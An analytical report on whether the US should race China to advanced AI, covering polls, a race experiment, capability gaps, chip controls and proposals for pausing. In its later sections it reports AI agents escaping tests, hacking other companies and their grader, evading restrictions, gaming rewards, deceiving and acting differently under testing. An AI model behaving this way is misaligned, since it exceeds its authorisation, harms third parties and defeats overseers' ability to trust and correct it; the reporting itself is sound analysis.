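When the United States won the race to build the atomic bomb in 1945, it controlled the weapon. It could still lose a war or have an accident, but its arsenal could not form plans or resist being dismantled. A country that wins a race to superintelligence may not be able to control the system it builds, and none of these cases can show how likely that is.

Halting AI development today would also cost the economy more than the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan would have, and it would meet more opposition. In 1946, nuclear power stations did not yet exist, so governments could have handed every dangerous nuclear activity to the United Nations without disrupting the economy. AI already has many civilian uses, and private companies lead its development.

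Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after reaching this position. There is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state, so AI rivals may never reach a similar balance.

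The history is still useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that a nuclear policy can be instructive because the reasons for its success are missing from AI, and that old proposals such as the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan widen the range of ideas that governments will consider. The cases are also good evidence about how people and institutions behave. Whatever the technology, officials will probably misjudge their rivals, keep secrets from their own citizens and find new reasons to continue a large project.

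These historical cases are poor evidence about how often gambles of this kind succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is a single observation, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. The record also suffers from survivorship bias. If a hundred worlds had run the same risk of a nuclear war that killed everyone, the historians in the surviving worlds would all find a record without extinction, whether the risk had been 1% or 90%.

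Near misses are somewhat more informative because survivors can count them. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war, but several such incidents suggest that the Cold War was more dangerous than its peaceful end implies.

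## What surveys and experiments show

Estimates of how likely a superintelligence is to escape control are people's guesses, because there are no past cases to count. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of a question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third set a limit of 100 years.

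The 1,321 researchers who answered the first version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad. A government that considers each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, just as it should average its own estimates of a risk before working out a break-even ratio.

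But neither figure can be used directly in that ratio, because the researchers estimated the total risk and the ratio depends on how much racing would add to it. In the survey, they disagreed on a question closer to racing: whether faster or slower global progress over the next five years would be best for humanity.

People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at predicting how it will affect the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Results can also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, but people who attend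 an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

### What national security officials would accept

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and reported the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these practitioners, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

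The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) also reports that 40% of survey respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. The other 60% presumably thought it less likely or gave no estimate. Many of them must expect a loss of control to be mostly survivable, unless their answers about catastrophe and loss of control were inconsistent.

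Respondents then said how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% estimated that the actual risk was at or above the most they would accept. This is unusually direct evidence of how much safety experienced officials would give up to be first. The Department of War took a different view in its January 2026 AI strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

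The 61% figure is less decisive than it looks. It includes respondents whose risk estimate exactly matched their limit. Respondents could also think the total risk was too high and still want the United States to lead, because they expected a Chinese lead to be more dangerous. The respondents were not a random sample of officials. But after the survey closed, laboratories disclosed several cases of AI models breaking out of their tests, and Tkeshelashvili is sure these would have influenced the answers.

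### Speed against safety

Americans prefer caution by large margins when pollsters ask them to choose between speed and safety. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly from the start, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted quick development, even if that led to mistakes.

Gallup found that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Even among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of these respondents may have been thinking about their privacy.

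The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from late September and early October 2025. In the survey, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 34% who would allow superhuman AI after such proof and 30% who would not allow it even then.

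The institute published the poll alongside its public call for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also described superhuman AI to respondents before asking about it, which could have affected their answers. (It helped fund the survey of national security practitioners too.)

But pollsters without such a campaign have found similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) cites a September poll in which about half of voters thought AI was developing too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half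 of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

There is less agreement about stopping. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A pause "until it is proven safe" is easier to support than an open-ended stop, and respondents may not consider how long the proof would take. The safer conclusion is probably that most Americans want slower development.

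Fear of extinction is hard to track for the same reason. In March 2025 a YouGov poll found 37% of American adults concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Some of the increase may be real, given the disclosures that summer, but a "potential threat" to survival is also a much weaker claim than the end of the human race.

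### Beating China against caution

Most of these questions leave out the main reason for hurrying. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked only about that reason. When 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI from 0 to 10, 72% gave it at least 6 and 37% gave it 10. RAND took this as a resounding yes on whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. But the question didn't mention any downside to winning, and most people would like their country to lead in almost anything if there were none.

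Support for AI competition looks weaker when compared with support for other goals. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and people over 64 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to say so.

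A few pollsters have made respondents choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. In the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority had supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's development. Voters can consistently want both stricter rules and an American lead, because chip controls can slow China without reducing safety work at home.

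An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, shows how much answers depend on wording. Asked which was the greater risk to American safety, more people chose the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than chose rapid AI development in the United States. Even so, only a minority favoured rapid development. In polling that TIME reported in 2024, a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without regulation at home. A person could give both answers, because someone who fears China more than AI could still want safety rules if abandoning them wouldn't help against China. Americans are unsure whether it would help. Gallup found that 87% thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within two decades, but only 37% thought advancing the technology would reduce national security risks, while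 41% thought it would increase them.

The question about giving up the lead also assumes that the United States has one. In Pew's survey, 12% of Americans thought their country was ahead of China in developing AI, 36% thought China was ahead, and 33% weren't sure. People who think the United States has already lost the lead may not see risking it as much of a sacrifice.

A more basic problem is that losing a lead is much milder than living under a permanent tyranny. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that few Americans expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, so most respondents probably did not have an intelligence explosion in mind. An advocate of racing can therefore argue that respondents rejected a race without understanding what defeat would mean, though they may not have been picturing extinction either. None of these polls posed the kind of trade-off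 needed to test the ethical question, such as a 10-point rise in the chance of extinction in return for a 20-point fall in the chance of Chinese domination.

### Whose consent the polls measure

These polls are fairly good evidence that most Americans have not agreed to give up safety for speed, which weakens any claim by their government to be taking the risk on their behalf. The polls don't settle whether racing is permissible, since voters can be mistaken about the danger, and even a unanimous American vote to race would not mean that the farmer in Kenya had consented. Americans seem to partly recognise this. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, just ahead of national governments.

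Opinion abroad is harder to judge. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but respondents trusted China less. This is some evidence that outsiders would prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. The poll did not ask about speed and safety, so it doesn't show that they would accept more danger to help the United States win. American polls also can't show what people in China would accept, though a lasting agreement to slow down might depend on it.

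### Races in the laboratory

People do not always act as they tell pollsters they would. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online race game in pairs for money. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half and earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

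The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. The game's rules imply roughly these average earnings for a player in a nine-round race:

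| Player's choices, rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe, always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 90%, two careful players would earn more than eight times as much as two reckless ones. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a careful rival wins the whole prize at little risk, so caution is hard to sustain.

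Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often players chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%. They had predicted that players would choose it less often at 90%. A player's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. In their fullest analysis, when the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits a trust dilemma better than it fits the belief that a rival will race regardless. It also supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry that starting to race gives the other side a reason to follow.

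The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead did not reduce the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. They also warn that the patterns don't prove what caused a player's choices.

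Only the reckless player could suffer the setback in the game, whereas people in a country that holds back in a real race to AGI may still die in its rival's accident, which removes one of the reasons for holding back. But the players were risking small sums, and a government that is risking its whole population might be more careful. Nearly half of the players were South African, none had to answer to voters or generals, and each race was over quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how recklessness spreads between two competitors than about how much of it to expect from Washington or Beijing.

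War games can bring in players with more relevant experience by asking officials and experts to act as governments in an invented crisis. They are good for finding moves and misunderstandings that nobody had planned for, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on such exercises when they wrote their survey questions. But war games are a poor source of probabilities, because the designer decides the facts that a government would most like to know: how far ahead the rival is, what each side can see of the other's progress and how easily the AI escapes.

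## What observation shows about the present competition

Testers estimate how far China is behind the United States by giving American and Chinese models the same problems and working out how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. In a war game, this gap can be an assumption chosen by the designers.

### How large is the American lead?

Until the end of 2025, the United States led China by about seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier (the most capable at the time) since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models matched the frontier models of late 2024.

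The results for 2026 vary more. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared its own results with DeepSeek's. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), then placed Kimi K3 on two indexes, one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and one from Epoch.

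| Chinese model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that CAISI chose | about 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index (scaling01's estimate) | about 5 |

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train their models for published tests, and a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't reveal a large gap. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

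CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, but it belongs to one of the competing governments. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and argues that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch's average, so the size of the gap is less doubtful than whether it is widening.

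News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. The Next Web (2026) reported 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave a figure of 6% for June, from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures compare scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising and how close they are to the maximum.

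The gap looks larger in hacking, which is probably the quickest route to a decisive advantage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model could have done a few years ago. These tests are few and preliminary, and they cover only one skill.

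All the figures in the table describe the past, but the government in the opening example needs to know how long the rival will take to reach what the best American laboratory has now. scaling01 projects that the fastest Chinese companies will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its announcement in April, and that the overall Chinese trend will reach that level after 11 months. The margins of error run from under seven months to over 14. Outsiders also learn of a model late. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before the announcement.

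If these projections are roughly right, the United States could spend six months on safety work and still be first, but only narrowly. No single American company could do the same, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The companies therefore have no time for safety work mostly because of competition with each other.

### Chips, copying and open releases

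Computing power is the largest American advantage. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways.

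One way to narrow the gap with American laboratories is distillation, or training on the answers of American models. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it, but analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it isn't the only explanation. Chinese developers have also become more efficient, and they have invented techniques that American laboratories now use.

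Chinese developers may now lose some of these advantages. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to restrict their use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Z.AI has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives a similar account, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months. However, Z.AI released a smaller model that week, which it says performs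 like one several times the size. The lead is probably growing again, but of these effects only Z.AI's delay has been observed so far, and the rest are forecasts.

If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, American caution gives China less of an advantage than it seems to. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that slowing the release of American models might slow Chinese ones too, without any treaty, but admits that this is speculation. Z.AI's delay is slight evidence for this. A laboratory that tests a finished model for six months before releasing it also keeps competitors from training on its answers during that time. Delaying release wouldn't slow a rival that had stolen the model or could manage without copying.

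Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. CAISI (2026) judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the American frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. A lead over China is therefore not much longer than a lead over anyone else who can afford the hardware, including criminals. The safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American testers asked, and no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Winning a race against Beijing would not stop these downloads, though an advocate of racing might still take them as a reason to hurry.

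### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government and its companies describe their aims differently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* looks at the government's plans. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest of them, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

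Chinese company heads are more ambitious. The chiefs of DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treats AGI as the beginning and superintelligence as the goal. In the roadmap's last stage, AI systems improve themselves and surpass people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years.

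Chinese companies' funding is harder to judge than their statements. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, although these totals probably leave out much of what a company like Alibaba spends from its own funds. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so it could now raise far more money. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models are the way to AGI and think that an AI must learn by acting in the physical world.

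Alexander thinks China has chosen to be a "fast follower". It accepts being a year or two behind in models while it learns to make its own chips, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones before the United States does. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since a government that did probably wouldn't be so calm about getting it second. He thinks Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, is an exception.

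The published plans are limited evidence, because a government with a secret project would not announce it in a five-year plan. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons. But data centres are harder to hide than a germ weapons programme because they need much more space and electricity, so the absence of concentrated computing power is better evidence than what the plans omit. It shows what the Chinese government was doing up to the spring of 2026, not what it might do after another year of American progress and tighter chip controls. Even so, an American official who is 90% sure that China will race whatever the United States does is too confident on this evidence.

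The companies' ambitions still matter, because a company could lose control of a superintelligence whether or not its government had wanted one. But to dominate other countries with superintelligence, China's government would have to take up the project itself, and so far it seems to have other priorities. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about Chinese domination than about a careless Chinese accident.

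### Who promotes the story of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" in his 2026 essay "The most dangerous fiction". He also co-wrote "When the chips are down", an April 2026 study of how technology companies have used the idea. Transformer's investigation draws on that study.

Transformer's earliest example from an AI laboratory is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests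 said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every request, including looser copyright rules.

Some companies and people have profited more directly. Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress and the Pentagon about China while they were winning large defence contracts. Soon after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. It now manages more than $1.5 billion.

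People also use the same story to argue for opposite policies, so it probably does little to help choose between them. Anthropic and officials in the Biden administration used it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips there, says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

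Transformer also has a potential conflict of interest because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded think tanks that pressed for chip controls. The article discloses this funding.

The rivalry could still be real. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and independent testers find Chinese models within months of the frontier. Amodei warns that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. A government can also change its intentions much faster than it can build an industry. If the United States waited until Beijing announced a race, China might already have the laboratories and engineers it needed to start immediately.

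This reply is a good answer to anyone who denies that there is a competition, since the two countries clearly compete over chips, customers and military uses of AI. It gives less support to the claim that China's government is rushing to build superintelligence, which the case for cutting safety work requires. A country can watch for new Chinese data centres, in case that changes, without using up its safety margin.

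The United States doesn't perfectly fit the story of a race to AGI either. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", but is largely about getting the world to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. A Chinese analyst might conclude from such statements alone that Washington wasn't racing to AGI, but would conclude the opposite from listening to American company heads.

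But Chinese officials mostly hear the talk of dominance. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo expects the story to become self-fulfilling in this way. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

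### How much lead does safety work cost?

Alexander accepts for argument's sake that there is a race, and asks how much American safety rules would slow the United States. The main bills of 2025 would have required large developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers. Two non-profit organisations that run such tests have budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. He expects the next generation of models to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost.

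People at the laboratories told Alexander that paperwork and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With costs 2% higher, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

His figures also allow a rough estimate in days. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then falling from 10 to 9.8 costs between three and six days. The other policies and assumptions that he discusses cost far more:

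| Change | American advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Current and likely safety demands (2%) | 10 to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten demands that each cost 10% | 10 to 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | 10 to about 2 | 8 to 17 months |

Since the measured lead is shorter than one to two years, all three losses may be smaller than those in the table, but their proportions would stay the same. Selling the chips would shorten the lead about 80 times as much as the safety demands would. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have supported selling the chips. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead, for example by making data centres harder to steal from.

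The estimate is convincing for the laws it covers, but those laws mostly require companies to test and report, and don't require anyone to stop. The six months of safety work in the opening example would be a delay, and would reduce the lead by about as much as the ten expensive demands in the table. So Alexander has shown that a great deal of safety work would barely reduce the lead, but he hasn't shown this for all of it. A government could adopt everything on his list without facing the dilemma unless the tests showed that a model was dangerous.

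OpenAI got such a result in 2026. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited two to six weeks longer than planned. Similarly, scaling01 guesses that more thorough testing by American companies makes their lead look about a month shorter than it is. Engineers can keep working on the next model while a release is delayed, so the companies presumably lose less of their lead in the laboratory.

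### Has competition reduced safety?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, while Anthropic was at most weeks away, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because customers don't want a deceptive assistant and a better model was nearly ready. The decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if fixing the problem took six months, or if customers would never notice the fault.

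METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is less encouraging. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but more because the models were not capable enough than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If METR is right, much of today's safety depends on limits to AI's capabilities that every company is working to overcome.

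This year OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left their test environments, entered other organisations' computers or worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In some cases the companies took months to notice or to tell the people affected. Rendall and colleagues cite this year's investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards they are trained on. They add that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which makes good test results less reassuring.

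The incidents show that companies gave agents more freedom than they could supervise. They don't show that competition was the reason. A company with no rivals could also be careless, and a company that publishes its failures may be more careful than one that doesn't. Testing something dangerous will also reveal some danger. The delays in noticing the incidents are harder to excuse, because monitoring an agent is a much smaller burden than postponing a model.

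The incidents also bear on the argument that the more careful country should reach artificial general intelligence first. American developers test and publish more than Chinese ones, but this year's failures happened at two of the companies that talk most about safety. Chinese developers publish so little that outsiders can't tell whether their agents behave better or worse.

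## What attempts at restraint and agreement have shown

A government that wants to spend six months on safety work and still be first may need its rival to slow down too. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have tried to bring this about.

### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed, was setting up a new one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. The organisers wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but there was no system for doing so, so each company would have had to stop and hope that the others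 did too. The episode shows that companies ignore a request of this kind, but it doesn't show that they would break an agreement.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Such a ban would last as long as the safety work took, but it would also stop the companies from building superintelligence, which is the main purpose of several of them.

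AI companies began to ask for restraint in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a way to pause AI worldwide. By then its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same conditions, an arrangement loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

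On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi.

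This was a much smaller request than the earlier ones, since nobody had to slow down yet, and signing it required little of the signatories. But they were asking the government for the power to hold back their own employers, which people who wanted to race at any cost would be unlikely to do. Their situation seems closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

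In September Amodei called for slowing down now, partly because he believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer. He writes that this is mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The blog Noahpinion describes an open-ended safety research project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%.

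Amodei's other reason is the escape of OpenAI's agents. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

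He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
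- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, a condition that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls "the China clause". If they slowed down more, he argues, Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate the democracies militarily.

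This condition limits how much the plan can achieve without China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates of the American lead are well under a year. To get most of the benefit, the democracies would have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down too, and persuading China is probably the hardest step.

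The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, who wrote the analysis, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic did not postpone its offering, but OpenAI then did, citing safety, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of agreement.

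In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law to put these ideas into practice. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

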